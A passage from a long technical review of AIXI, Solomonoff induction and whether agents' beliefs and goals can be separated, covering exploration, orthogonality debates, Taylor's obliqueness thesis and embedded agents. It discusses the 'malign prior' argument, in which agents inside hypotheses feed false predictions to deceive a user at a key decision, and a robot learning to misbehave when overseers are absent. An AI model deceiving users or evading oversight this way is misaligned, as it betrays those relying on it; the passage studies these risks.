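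The measure is just as easy to rig. Suppose the agent's first action leads either to a reward of 1 forever or to a reward of 0 forever, and the measure gives this environment a weight of 0.999. Every policy then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action. Whoever rigs the measure can choose the environment so that AIXI's first action leads to the reward of 0. More generally, for any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a machine on which its score is arbitrarily close to the maximum.

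The third premise of the argument for the orthogonality thesis was that no agent does better than AIXI on average. That average now has to be based on AIXI's own universal machine. Each universal machine defines a different AIXI, which is the best agent by that machine's standard but may be very bad by another's.

Hutter had earlier shown that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property. Suppose a rival does better than the policy of always doing nothing in some environment. Then there must be some history after which the rival first acts. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent does nothing next and 0 forever if it acts. The rival does worse in that environment, so it doesn't do at least as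 well in every environment. The same proof works for any other policy.

One response is to allow only natural machines. A rule could require that the chosen machine and a standard one can run each other's programs with only a few extra bits, but someone would still have to choose the standard one. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that no stable ranking of that kind exists.

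Appealing to simplicity doesn't solve the problem either. *The Wrong Razor* (2026) shows that for any finite list of hypotheses, any prior that gives all of them some weight is within a factor of two of a simplicity prior for some code. For example, the dogmatic weights of 0.952 and 0.048 are within a factor of two of 1/2 and 1/32, the simplicity weights of 1-bit and 5-bit descriptions. A believer in hell can therefore choose a language in which hell is the simplest hypothesis.

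We rely on what we know about the world when we call the dogmatic machine perverse. The label seems reasonable, but the theory was supposed to explain how an agent could start without such knowledge.

### Bennett's claim to have refuted the thesis

In *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* (2025), the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett draws a much larger conclusion from these results, that intelligence and goals are not independent. He argues that intelligence depends on an agent's body, and that a body is biased towards some goals. He counts the universal machine as a kind of body because it interprets everything AIXI does. Changing it can make AIXI perform arbitrarily well or badly, and he says that all agents depend on their bodies in this way. He also argues that any policy can be optimal in the right body, and any body for the right goal.

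The idea comes from *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), in which Bennett compares the notion of intelligent software to Descartes's immaterial mind. If $f_1$ is the software, $f_2$ the machine that interprets it and $f_3$ the world, the outcome is $f_3(f_2(f_1))$. Bennett argues that nobody can say how well $f_1$ performs by itself, because the outcome also depends on $f_2$.

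This is a good argument against treating intelligence as a property of software alone. It has a basic problem as a refutation of the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis is about what is possible. If one body is bad for making paperclips, a paperclip maker can have a different one. Bennett's own premise that every policy is optimal in some body makes this easier to believe.

Bennett's first version argued against the "strong" orthogonality thesis, and he dropped the word "strong" in the second. But Yudkowsky's strong form also seems to survive the argument. If an agent that wants paperclips has the same body as one paid to make them, any bias in the body handicaps both equally.

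The comparison between a universal machine and a body is also doubtful. In AIXI's formula, the machine runs hypotheses about the environment. Changing the machine alters what the agent expects to happen if it goes left, but not what would happen. A single experiment could correct a dogmatic AIXI's false belief, but no experiment could remove a physical limitation such as a fish's lack of hands.

Bennett's argument is stronger against the claim that an agent's parts are separable. The two agents in the lit room had the same prior, but it kept only one of them ignorant. So a designer who replaces an agent's goal but keeps its prior cannot assume the new agent will be as competent as the old one.

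### Evidence that the agent never collects

AIXI can choose badly even without a contrived machine. Suppose it can stay where it is for a reward of 0.3 per step, or go somewhere new, where the reward would in fact be 0.9 per step. Its prior assigns a probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis that going leads to zero reward forever. Even if all its other hypotheses predicted the maximum reward of 1, AIXI would expect only 0.1 per step from going, so it stays.

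The agent learns nothing about going by staying. All its hypotheses predict a reward of 0.3 for staying, so the probability of 0.9 never changes. After 1,000 steps, it has lost 600 units of reward, even though all its predictions about the actions it took were correct.

The theory allows for this because AIXI's convergence guarantee is only *on-policy*. Leike and Hutter explain that AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value approaches the true value while it follows that policy.

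AIXI does experiment when the expected benefit is high enough. Suppose that after a bad result it would lose just one step before returning to its old place, and that its one other hypothesis is the true one. With 1,000 steps left, trying would have an expected total of 0.1 × 900 + 0.9 × 299.7, or about 360, against 300 for staying, so it should go. In the original example it stays because it predicts that the mistake would be permanent.

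What AIXI learns also depends on its rewards. If the reward for staying were only 0.05, going would be worth more (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09), so the agent would go and discover the truth. The two agents start with the same prior and have nearly the same environment, but the one with the smaller reward for staying learns more.

This is a practical problem for anyone who wants to reuse a predictor. Suppose a designer gives everything the first agent has learned to a new agent that collects photographs of unfamiliar places. Its forecasts about staying will be excellent, but its forecasts about going will be no better than the original prior, because the first agent's goal led it to stay.

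### Agents that seek knowledge

An agent that wanted information instead of reward would go at once. If going would settle which of two hypotheses is true, and their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the expected gain in information is

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1\approx 0.47\text{ bits}$$

while staying gains it nothing. Laurent Orseau, who helped to devise the delusion box, has designed *knowledge-seeking agents* on this principle. His original versions valued percepts that they had thought improbable. This works well when environments are deterministic, since an improbable percept rules out many programs. In a random environment, such an agent could spend its life tossing a coin, because each toss is a surprise. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter therefore designed a version for random environments that values changes in its beliefs about which hypothesis is true. If all its hypotheses agree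 that the coin is fair, it has no reason to toss it.

A knowledge-seeking agent still has a goal, which is the one that most improves its predictions. It would enter terrible conditions just to find out whether they existed, so few people would want to use one without supervision.

A less drastic remedy is to keep the reward and add exploration. Theorists measure success by a standard called *asymptotic optimality*. In its strong form, the agent's expected reward must eventually approach the best that any agent could achieve from the same position. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no agent can do this in every computable environment. The weak form requires only that the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best achievable shrink to zero on average over time. Orseau proved that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. The example of staying and going shows how it can fail, since the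 gap there stays at 0.6 forever.

Lattimore's agent BayesExp meets the weak standard, whatever universal machine it uses, by adding periods of exploration to a Bayesian agent. But Leike and Hutter doubt that the standard is good. To meet it, BayesExp has to take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet it by falling into a trap. If going really did lead to zero reward forever, an agent that went would afterwards be doing as well as any agent could in its position, and so would count as optimal.

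Some Bayesian agents need no such help. Leike and Hutter mention one that considers only worlds where its latest observation shows the whole state and it can always get from any state to any other. If its effective horizon also keeps growing, it meets even the strong standard. AIXI's prior lacks this restriction and includes worlds where mistakes are permanent, so a dogmatic prior can stop AIXI from exploring even when the real world has no traps.

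The designer has to supply the rule that determines when BayesExp explores, as with the horizon. The rule is neither a belief about the world nor one of the agent's goals. How much risk an agent should take in order to learn is partly a question of values, so the designer can hardly answer it without considering what the agent is for.

### Agents inside the hypotheses

In 2016, Paul Christiano argued in a blog post that Solomonoff's prior may be "malign", because some of its programs could contain agents who try to influence whoever uses it. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument more fully.

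The argument starts from the prior, which penalizes long programs but not slow ones. To predict what someone will type next, one program could simulate the person and the room they are in. Another could simulate the universe from its beginning and then pick out the person. The second program would take much longer to run, but its code could be shorter, since the start of the universe may be easier to describe than a room with a person in it.

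Some very short programs may simulate other universes in which intelligent life evolves. Xu's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. He guesses that 16 bytes would be enough for the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a way of reading output from one of the cells. He gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range.

The inhabitants of such a universe might discover that its laws are simple. They could infer that somewhere a predictor gives weight to a program that simulates them and reads its output from some easily described place. If they controlled that place, they would control the program's predictions. Xu imagines a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if not. We could make it print whatever we liked by putting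 the iron there or taking it away.

Suppose the inhabitants want to affect other universes. They could look for someone who uses Solomonoff's prior to make important decisions, work out what that person's instruments will record, and write it in the place they control. The program that simulates them would then predict correctly and keep its weight. When a big decision came, they could write a false prediction that would lead the person to do what they wanted.

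For this to work, their program must be about as short as the one that describes our universe and then picks out the right instrument. Xu thinks the inhabitants have an advantage because they need to consider only people who are worth influencing. He guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable version of the prior, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together, these restrictions would save about 30 to 40 bits.

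That is not enough by itself, since Xu's 16 bytes are 128 bits. But the inhabitants can also ignore universes without observers, and observers who never use such a prior. The argument depends on how many bits this saves, which nobody knows. If their program were 10 bits shorter than the honest program, it would have 1,024 times the weight.

Even if all this were true, the formula for the prior would still contain no goal. The goals would belong to the inhabitants of a hypothesis, and the predictor would treat what they write like any other output. But its predictions would serve the inhabitants' purposes, and its user might have no way to detect this.

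### Replies to the argument

The error bounds may not be an adequate defence against schemers. They hold however many schemers the prior contains, but they limit only how many errors there are, not when they happen, and one error about an important decision might be all a schemer needs. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers a predictor that must say what a person in a sealed room will write after a year of thought. The true answer arrives a year later, by which time people may already have acted on a false prediction.

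AIXI is in a worse position than a passive predictor. A commenter on Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) notes that a hypothesis whose program has inhabitants with goals could make false predictions about actions that the agent is unlikely to choose. If such a hypothesis predicted disaster from every action but one, AIXI might never take the others and so never discover that the predictions were false. A dogmatic prior would have the same effect, but in this case the program's inhabitants would have chosen the policy.

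Xu answers several objections. One is that a program that predicts well and later starts to deceive must be longer than one that only predicts well. He replies that the program only has to describe a universe whose inhabitants plan the deception, so the change of behaviour doesn't have to be written into it. Another objection is that inhabitants of different universes would want different things, so their efforts would cancel out. He replies that a program's weight falls so quickly with its length that one simple universe could dominate, and that few universes may have inhabitants who care about any particular decision.

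The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more fundamental doubt in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). The inhabitants of a computable universe could influence Solomonoff's prior, but they could not understand its users, because the prior is uncomputable and so they cannot simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but they could not influence those people. A practical method would have to favour fast programs, and a program that simulates an entire universe is extremely slow.

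A commenter replied that manipulation doesn't require a full simulation. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials decide whom to trust and exploit this without building a copy of the government. This shows that partial knowledge is sometimes enough, but not that it would be enough here, where the inhabitants must predict a stranger's data almost perfectly for a long time. nostalgebraist answered that a small error in an approximation can sometimes change a system's whole behaviour, and that this is likely in self-referential problems like this one.

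Wyeth, who had been sceptical, partly changed his mind in 2025. Solomonoff's method doesn't assume that the predictor runs on a computer that somebody built. Under the prior, its data could just as well come from the inside of a star, so it takes bits to explain why the data comes from a robot's camera. A hypothesis about inhabitants who only care about decision-makers explains this in few bits. People already know that their predictor is a machine that someone uses, so the source of the data wouldn't surprise them.

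He still sees many obstacles. The other universe must be simple, produce life fairly early, have enormous computing power and contain inhabitants who care about influencing universes they will never visit. The hypothesis that they will interfere also loses weight whenever an important moment passes without interference, though perhaps slowly. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index last edited in February 2026, lists ten posts on the subject, including one by Charlie Steiner, who accepts in the title that the prior is malign but says it's not a big deal.

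In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi argues that the problem doesn't depend on Solomonoff's prior. He imagines an oracle that honestly predicts whether people will later approve of going to war with aliens over territory. The oracle reasons that simulations of such a moment could greatly outnumber real ones, so it is probably in a simulation. It then works out what the simulators probably want, predicts that they will reward surrender, and advises people to give in.

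Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was to ask the oracle for a probability. Suppose there are a thousand simulated decisions for each real one, but the real one affects a million times as much as each simulated one. The oracle gives only about a 0.001 probability that the decision is real. But when the cases are weighted by their stakes, the real one counts about a thousand times as much as all the simulated ones together, so people should act as if the decision is real. Weighting by stakes is a plausible remedy, but the oracle can do it only if someone tells it how much each outcome matters.

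## Whether beliefs and goals can be separated in finite agents

Matolcsi's remedy for the oracle was to multiply each case's probability by its stakes. Every expected value calculation does this, and the agent's choice depends only on the products, so a higher probability can make up for lower stakes. Two agents with different beliefs and values can therefore make all the same choices. Jessica Taylor, who once worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses this as one of several arguments that real agents do not divide neatly into beliefs and goals. Other arguments start from the fact that a finite agent, unlike AIXI, has limited time to think and is part of the world it acts on.

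### Trading beliefs against values

Suppose an agent considers two worlds equally likely and has to choose between actions *a* and *b*. Taylor's method is to double the weight of one world, rescale the probabilities, and halve every utility in that world:

| | World 1 | World 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent's probabilities | 1/2 | 1/2 | |
| Utility of *a* | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Utility of *b* | 1 | 5 | 3 |
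| Second agent's probabilities | 2/3 | 1/3 | |
| Utility of *a* | 2 | 0 | 4/3 |
| Utility of *b* | 1/2 | 5 | 2 |

Both agents choose *b*. The change multiplies every expected utility by 2/3, so the ranking would stay the same with any number of actions.

The two agents still choose the same action after seeing new evidence. Suppose both see something that is three times as likely in world 1 as in world 2. The first agent's probability for world 1 rises to 3/4, which makes *a* worth 3 and *b* worth 2. The second agent's probability rises to 6/7, which makes *a* worth about 1.7 and *b* about 1.1, so both agents switch to *a*.

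The method works only if the outcome reveals which world is actual. If both worlds can produce the same ten-dollar note, the second agent would have to give one outcome two utilities. We can avoid this by including the world in the description of each outcome, as in "ten dollars in world 1" and "ten dollars in world 2".

In AIXI, a change in a program's probability cannot be offset by a change in its utility, because a reward of 1 counts as 1 whichever program printed it. This is possible in Mennen's version, which scores programs directly so that the agent can care about diamonds it cannot see. In his formula, a program's utility and its prior weight appear only as the product $u(q,a_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(q)}$, so making a program one bit longer and doubling its utility leaves every choice the same. The choices of Mennen's agent, which has goals about the world, therefore reveal less about its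 beliefs than AIXI's choices do.

Taylor adds that one could describe all agents as having the same utility function and differing only in their beliefs about what increases it. This is close to how AIXI works, since every AIXI agent maximizes reward and has to learn what produces it. She argues that intelligence clearly affects an agent's beliefs, so if beliefs and values are interchangeable, intelligence probably affects values too. She considers this argument weaker than her argument from limited reasoning.

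### What choices reveal about beliefs

Decision theorists met the same problem when they tried to infer a person's beliefs from her choices. If she would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, she presumably thinks heads more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out that this inference assumes she wants the prize equally however the coin lands. To meet this condition, Leonard Savage, whose theory derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences, included an axiom called State Neutrality, which requires her to rank outcomes the same way in every state of the world.

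But someone can rank outcomes the same way in two states and still care twice as much about them in one. An investor might think a boom and a slump equally likely but find a dollar twice as useful in a slump. She should then pay up to about 67 cents for a claim to one dollar in a slump. An observer who assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to her will conclude that she thinks a slump has probability 2/3. Traders in financial derivatives routinely use probabilities adjusted in this way.

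Another difficulty is that Savage's theory requires preferences over impossible acts. Lemonade is better on a hot day than a cold one, so to satisfy State Neutrality the outcome has to be something like "lemonade in hot weather". But the agent must also have preferences over every possible pairing of states with outcomes, including an act that produces lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold.

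The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided such acts by treating propositions as the objects of both belief and desire. "It rains" is a proposition, and so is "I take the bridge". If $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ are the different ways in which $p$ could be true, its desirability is

$$Des(p)=\sum_i Des(p_i)\,P(p_i\mid p)$$

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the main theorem about preferences of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* mentions that an agent's preferences do not determine a single probability function in the Jeffrey-Bolker theory.

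In *probability is real and value is complex*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski shows why with a picture. He draws each event as an arrow whose horizontal length is its probability $P$ and whose vertical length is its probability times its value, $Q=PV$. If two events cannot both happen, the arrow for "one or the other" is the sum of their arrows. The slope $Q/P$ is the event's value, so the agent prefers events with steeper arrows. Rotating the picture changes all the probabilities and values, but as long as no arrow passes the vertical, the slopes stay in the same order, and so do the agent's preferences.

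His example is a traveller who can go left or right and does not know which she will do. In L-world, a golden city lies to the left and bandits to the right. In R-world, there is a pleasant village on the right and a swamp on the left. A rotation of 30 degrees, followed by rescaling, gives these figures:

| Event | Probability before | Value before | Probability after | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
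| L-world, go left | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| L-world, go right | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| R-world, go left | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| R-world, go right | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |

Going left was worth 0.25 before the rotation and going right was worth −0.25. Afterwards they are worth 0.97 and 0.29, so the traveller should still go left. But her beliefs have become very strange. Before the rotation, her choice of path told her nothing about which world she was in. Now, if she goes left, she should think it about 75% likely that she is in R-world, where the left path leads to the swamp.

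A reader of Demski's post found it hard to see how an action could be correlated with a hidden fact. Demski agreed that this was peculiar but said it follows from the axioms. Another reader asked why anyone should regard the rotation as more than a clever mathematical trick. A third preferred the approach of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who justified the rules of probability by requiring beliefs to be consistent and introduced utility later. Jaynes's approach seems right for an agent whose beliefs we can examine directly, but it doesn't help an observer who sees only choices.

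The rotation has a limit. The arrow for the golden city starts at 45 degrees, so turning the picture by another 45 would reduce the city's probability to zero. If values had no upper or lower limit, any rotation would push some arrow past the vertical, and the agent's preferences would determine its probabilities. AIXI instead avoids the problem by assigning no probabilities to its own actions, so they cannot be evidence about which world it is in.

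Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, also started from choices, and tried to derive Solomonoff's method without assuming that the agent has beliefs. The agent considers bets that each list the reward it would get under every possible program for the environment. It must accept any bet that cannot lose, and if it accepts two bets separately, it must accept them together. An agent that follows such rules for a large class of bets behaves as if it had given each program a weight and calculated the expected reward. The agent must also predict with programs, base their initial weights only on their length, and leave the relative weights of programs that still fit unchanged after new observations. Similar principles for environments that respond to actions lead to AIXI.

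Sunehag and Hutter's method has to use one set of weights for every list of rewards. This supports separating beliefs from goals only if a unit of reward matters equally to the agent in every world. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, but a unit of reward matters twice as much to the agent in world 1 as in world 2. It should accept a bet that wins 3 units in world 1 and loses 4 in world 2. The method would give world 1 a weight of 2/3, which combines the agent's belief with how much it cares about reward there. This problem doesn't affect AIXI, which maximizes reward by definition.

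### Changing the goal inside the agent

The trade shows that choices may fail to identify an agent's beliefs and goals, but the agent may still have separate parts for them. The two agents in the first table could be programs that each store one list of probabilities and another of utilities. Suppose a designer gives both the same new list of utilities, in which *a* is worth 4 in world 1 and nothing in world 2, and *b* is worth nothing in world 1 and 5 in world 2. The first agent now chooses *b*, which has an expected utility of 2.5, against 2 for *a*. The second chooses *a*, which has an expected utility of about 2.7, against 1.7 for *b*. The agents had never disagreed before, but now that they share the same goals, their different choices show that their beliefs already differed.

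An agent also has less room to trade beliefs for values as evidence comes in. After ten observations that are each three times as likely in world 1, both agents give world 1 a probability above 0.9999. Halving all the utilities in world 1 then has almost no effect on their choices, because the other world is so improbable. So the beliefs that an agent could trade for values are mainly those that its evidence has not settled, such as the choice between two programs that print the same percepts.

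The duality therefore makes it harder to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. It is a weak argument against separate parts for beliefs and goals, and a weaker one against the independence of goals, because redescribing an agent's beliefs as values doesn't rule out any agent.

### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Taylor's *obliqueness thesis* holds that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading all agents to the same ones, and that agents tend not to divide into beliefs that converge and values that stay fixed. She rejects the *diagonality thesis*, her formulation of an idea from the philosopher Nick Land, which says that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. She also rejects Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which she takes to imply that the code for an agent should be about as long as the code for its intelligence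 plus the code for its goal.

Taylor's main argument is that perfect Bayesian reasoning takes too much computation for anyone to carry out in a complicated world. Agents of limited intelligence have to approximate it, so their preferences will often be inconsistent. Someone might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. If they pay a cent for each swap, they can end up with the drink they started with and three cents less. A more intelligent agent would be likely to notice this and change its preferences. So intelligence and values are correlated, and very inconsistent preferences limit how intelligent an agent can be. Taylor objects that arguments that start from ideal Bayesian agents avoid this issue by assuming extreme intelligence from the beginning. The objection applies to the argument from AIXI.

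But consistency puts few limits on what an agent wants. The tea drinker can repair her preferences by reversing any one of the three, and she cannot work out which one from intelligence alone. A reader made the related point to Taylor that people often have goals they lack the ability to achieve, and that this is not odd. Taylor answered that some values require a certain kind of mind, since animals that cannot do mathematics will not value mathematical beauty as mathematicians do. The reader replied that this is about understanding a goal, not working out how to achieve it.

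Bostrom had already made an exception for goals too complicated for a simple mind, and Taylor's examples mostly fall under it. They provide little evidence about whether a very capable agent could want only paperclips. Taylor thinks such agents seem possible, and gives this as a rough argument against the diagonality thesis. She disagrees with Yudkowsky more about how natural or likely it is for a very capable agent to have such a goal.

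Taylor also argues that Yudkowsky's story about aliens who pay for paperclips relies on the interchange of beliefs and values, because it replaces an odd desire for paperclips with an odd belief about payment. She adds that a more intelligent person would revise their beliefs about which aliens were honest and what the aliens would count as a paperclip, and so would change their strategy. Yudkowsky could accept all this, since a paperclip maximizer would also revise its strategy as it learned. The question of what counts as a paperclip is harder for him, because it concerns the content of the goal.

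Two of Taylor's other arguments come from problems that AIXI also has: goals can lose their meaning in a new model of the world, and hypotheses can contain agents with aims of their own. Another argument is that people who think longer about ethics tend to notice symmetries and adjust their values to fit. She finds it hard to describe this as an improvement in beliefs about values that never change. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends the Jeffrey-Bolker theory to agents who refine their values as well as their beliefs. It proves a version of the theorem that information has value, in which the agent gains a refinement of its values. So a theory of rational choice does not have to treat values as fixed, but this does not show whether intelligent agents would in fact change theirs.

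Taylor's rough guess at how oblique the relationship is puts intelligence and values 3 degrees apart, which is almost diagonal, though she admits it is unclear what question this answers. One reader guessed 60 degrees, and neither had a way to measure the angle.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

AIXI knows everything that follows from its hypotheses, because its formula uses the output of every program. A finite agent can know all the rules of a calculation and still not know the answer. For example, before computing the trillionth digit of π, it might assign a probability of one half to that digit being even.

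*Logical induction*, an algorithm from MIRI, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements in this situation. It runs a kind of betting market among a growing number of programs, and a theorem prover settles the bets as it proves or refutes statements. The algorithm is computable but far too slow for practical use.

Some mathematical statements can be neither proved nor refuted from a given set of axioms. Two logical inductors might settle on probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7 for the same undecidable statement without either making a mistake. Taylor takes this as evidence against the diagonality thesis, since more thinking would not bring their probabilities together. He also finds no part of an inductor that stays fixed under reflection, as a goal is supposed to. No inductor can tell in advance which statements are undecidable, and its probabilities for them move as it makes them consistent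 with its other probabilities. This makes it hard to treat the lasting difference between the two inductors as a difference in values and everything else in them as belief.

She suggests adding a symbol for utility to the language the inductor reasons in. The inductor's judgments of an outcome's utility would then change as it thought more. A defender of fixed goals could reply that only its estimates had changed. That is a good answer when there is a fact to estimate, as with the digit of π, but when the statement is undecidable, it is less clear what the estimates are about.

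A reader objected that the strong form of the orthogonality thesis already makes an exception for the difficulty of achieving a goal. If achieving a goal depends on an undecidable statement, the difficulty comes from the goal itself. The objection works for goals of that kind, but it doesn't address the more general point that the inductor has no obvious boundary between belief and value.

Researchers at MIRI tried for some time to reinterpret logical induction as Bayesian updating from a fixed prior, which might have isolated a part that never changes. They did not succeed, though Taylor says someone may still find such a division. The argument is weaker because logical induction is not a design for an agent. It has no goal until a designer adds one, and the designer could make that goal a separate part.

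Some finite devices store beliefs and goals separately, so the separation is not purely a result of unlimited computation. A navigation app, for example, stores a map and a destination, and the driver can change the destination without changing the map. But the map was made for drivers. It leaves out footpaths because nobody had a reason to use memory on them, so an owner who wants to walk across the hills will need a different map. An ideal agent could store everything, but a finite one has to choose what to learn, and it makes sense to base this choice partly on its goal. The goal may then be easy to replace, while the agent's knowledge remains suited to the old one.

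### Agents that are part of their world

AIXI's formula runs outside its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating him. Nothing in the game can overwrite AIXI's policy, so its predictor and its goal are both safe by assumption. An *embedded agent* is part of the world it acts on. It stores its forecasts and its goal in physical memory, so a strong magnet could damage either or both.

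AIXI can learn a lot about a robot body it controls. If someone crosses the wires so that action 1 begins to have the effect of action 2, the result is another computable environment, and some program in AIXI's mixture describes it. But AIXI always expects to keep choosing its actions by the same formula. It also cannot fully model itself, because AIXI is incomputable and all its hypotheses are computable.

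*The problem with AIXI* presents the dispute as a dialogue between Rob, who speaks for the author and Yudkowsky, and Xia, an imaginary defender of AIXI. Rob worries that a robot controlled by AIXI would drop an anvil on its own head because it doesn't understand that this would end its ability to think. Xia suggests lowering its reward whenever it lifts the anvil, instead of editing its beliefs. This is a practical example of the trade in the first table, since a change in reward makes up for a missing belief.

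Rob replies that the robot would learn what its programmers consider dangerous, and so would ignore any threat they failed to notice. It might also discover that the punishments stop when nobody is near the button. Punishment can therefore replace a belief about physical damage only in situations the programmers foresaw. A correct belief would also work in situations they didn't foresee, and for almost any goal. This is a practical reason to keep beliefs and values separate, even where one could stand in for the other.

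Xia also argues that AIXI will come to rely on a program that models its physical situation if that program predicts better than the others. Rob answers that programs gain weight only by predicting past percepts, and those percepts include no example of the robot's own destruction. A simpler program could fit the same percepts and predict that experience will continue after the anvil falls. Rob's argument seems stronger, because AIXI cannot collect the evidence it needs and survive to use it.

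The most direct remedy is to have the agent predict its own actions in the same way as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study a version called joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's method to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the predictor never reliably learns even a very simple environment in which each percept repeats the last action. These sequences are uncomputable, and in the proof, an adversary chooses them. Joint AIXI might never produce one, so whether it would behave well in practice is an open question. Wyeth and Hutter also show that rescaling the predictor's probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment.

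### An agent that predicts itself

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop the idea much further. Their agent's hypotheses are *universes*, each of which describes the agent together with its environment. If $w(\lambda\mid h)$ is the weight of universe $\lambda$ after history $h$, taking action $a$ changes it to

$$w(\lambda\mid h,a)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)}$$

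where $\rho$ is the weighted average over all the universes. A universe gains weight if it gave the action a higher probability than the average did. Unlike AIXI, this agent can therefore learn something about the world from its own actions.

This makes a difference when the world contains similar agents. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The agent considers four universes:

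| Agent's action | Other player's action | Weight | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 0.4 | 3 |
| Defect | Defect | 0.4 | 1 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0.1 | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0.1 | 5 |

If the agent cooperates, the probability that the other player does too is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, so its expected reward is 2.4. If it defects, its expected reward is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, so it should cooperate. An agent that believes the other player has a 50% chance of cooperating regardless of its own choice would expect 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it should defect.

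Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent has good reason to expect such similarities, because two AIs may be copies of one model or may have found the same solution to a problem. A simplicity prior also makes them more probable. If one agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, two unrelated agents take about 2,000, but two copies take little more than 1,000.

Philosophers disagree about whether an action should count as evidence in this way. Evidential decision theorists say it should, while causal decision theorists consider only what the action causes. The correlation between two copies of one program is real, whereas the correlation between the traveller's action and the world in Demski's rotated picture came only from redescribing the same preferences. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* argues that the Jeffrey-Bolker theory suits embedded agents better than Savage's, because it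 lets an agent have beliefs about itself and doesn't make it consider things it thinks impossible. If so, the theory better suited to embedded agents is also one in which preferences do not determine a single set of probabilities.

For the agent's predictions to converge to the truth, its hypotheses must include its actual universe. This condition is called a *grain of truth*, and it is hard to satisfy because the agent is part of that universe. Adding the agent's current policy to the hypotheses changes its beliefs, which may change its policy, and the new policy may be missing from the hypotheses. One solution uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can also consult it. Meulemans and colleagues extend this solution to their agents and also construct an alternative. Wyeth and Hutter regard reflective oracles as an excellent approach, but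 note that the resulting version of AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would handle improving itself.

An embedded agent can still keep its beliefs separate from its goals. The agent in the prisoner's dilemma has a predictive model and maximizes expected reward, though its hypotheses describe the agent and its surroundings together. Self-AIXI, an earlier design by Elliot Catt and colleagues, separates those too, with one set of beliefs about its own policy and another about the environment. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), which Taylor co-wrote, suggests that this separation arguably describes how people plan, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will end up following.

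However, self-prediction makes it harder to replace an agent's goal. An agent's actions depend on its goal, so a model that predicts those actions well contains information about the goal. Meulemans and colleagues point out that changing an agent's prior or its way of planning changes the universe it is trying to predict. The same must be true of changing its reward, and its learned forecasts of its own behaviour may then be wrong.

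How much this matters depends on how the agent plans. The optimal version replaces the forecast of its own actions with whatever policy it is evaluating, so out-of-date forecasts of those actions do little direct harm. A version that needs less computation, like Self-AIXI, looks one step ahead and assumes it will then act as its self-model predicts. Suppose it has always ignored a room, and a designer now gives it a reward of 1 for entering. It must first open the door, and its self-model predicts only a 1% chance that it will then go in. It therefore values opening the door at about 0.01, and will prefer any other action with an immediate reward of 0.1. The optimal version would value opening the door at 1.

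The version that needs less computation has one advantage as an embedded agent. It evaluates the future by what it expects to do, so if it has learned that a magnet would scramble its later choices, it can take this into account. The optimal version assumes that it will carry out its chosen policy whatever happens, much as AIXI does.

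## Agents that learn what pays without a separate world model

AIXI, Self-AIXI and the embedded agents all have a *world model*, a part that predicts what will follow from their actions. Many practical systems have none. A *model-free agent* learns directly how good its actions are, much as the commuter might learn that the tunnel usually gets her to work sooner without thinking about roadworks. If such an agent could do as well as AIXI, high general ability would not require separate parts for predicting the world and valuing it.

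### Predicting reward instead of the world

*A Model-Free Universal AI*, by Yegon Kim and Juho Lee, describes the first agent of this kind with a proof that it is nearly optimal in very general environments. They call it Universal AI with Q-Induction, or AIQI. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that predict percepts. AIQI's hypotheses predict a single number, the *return*, which is the discounted total of the agent's own rewards over the next $H$ steps:

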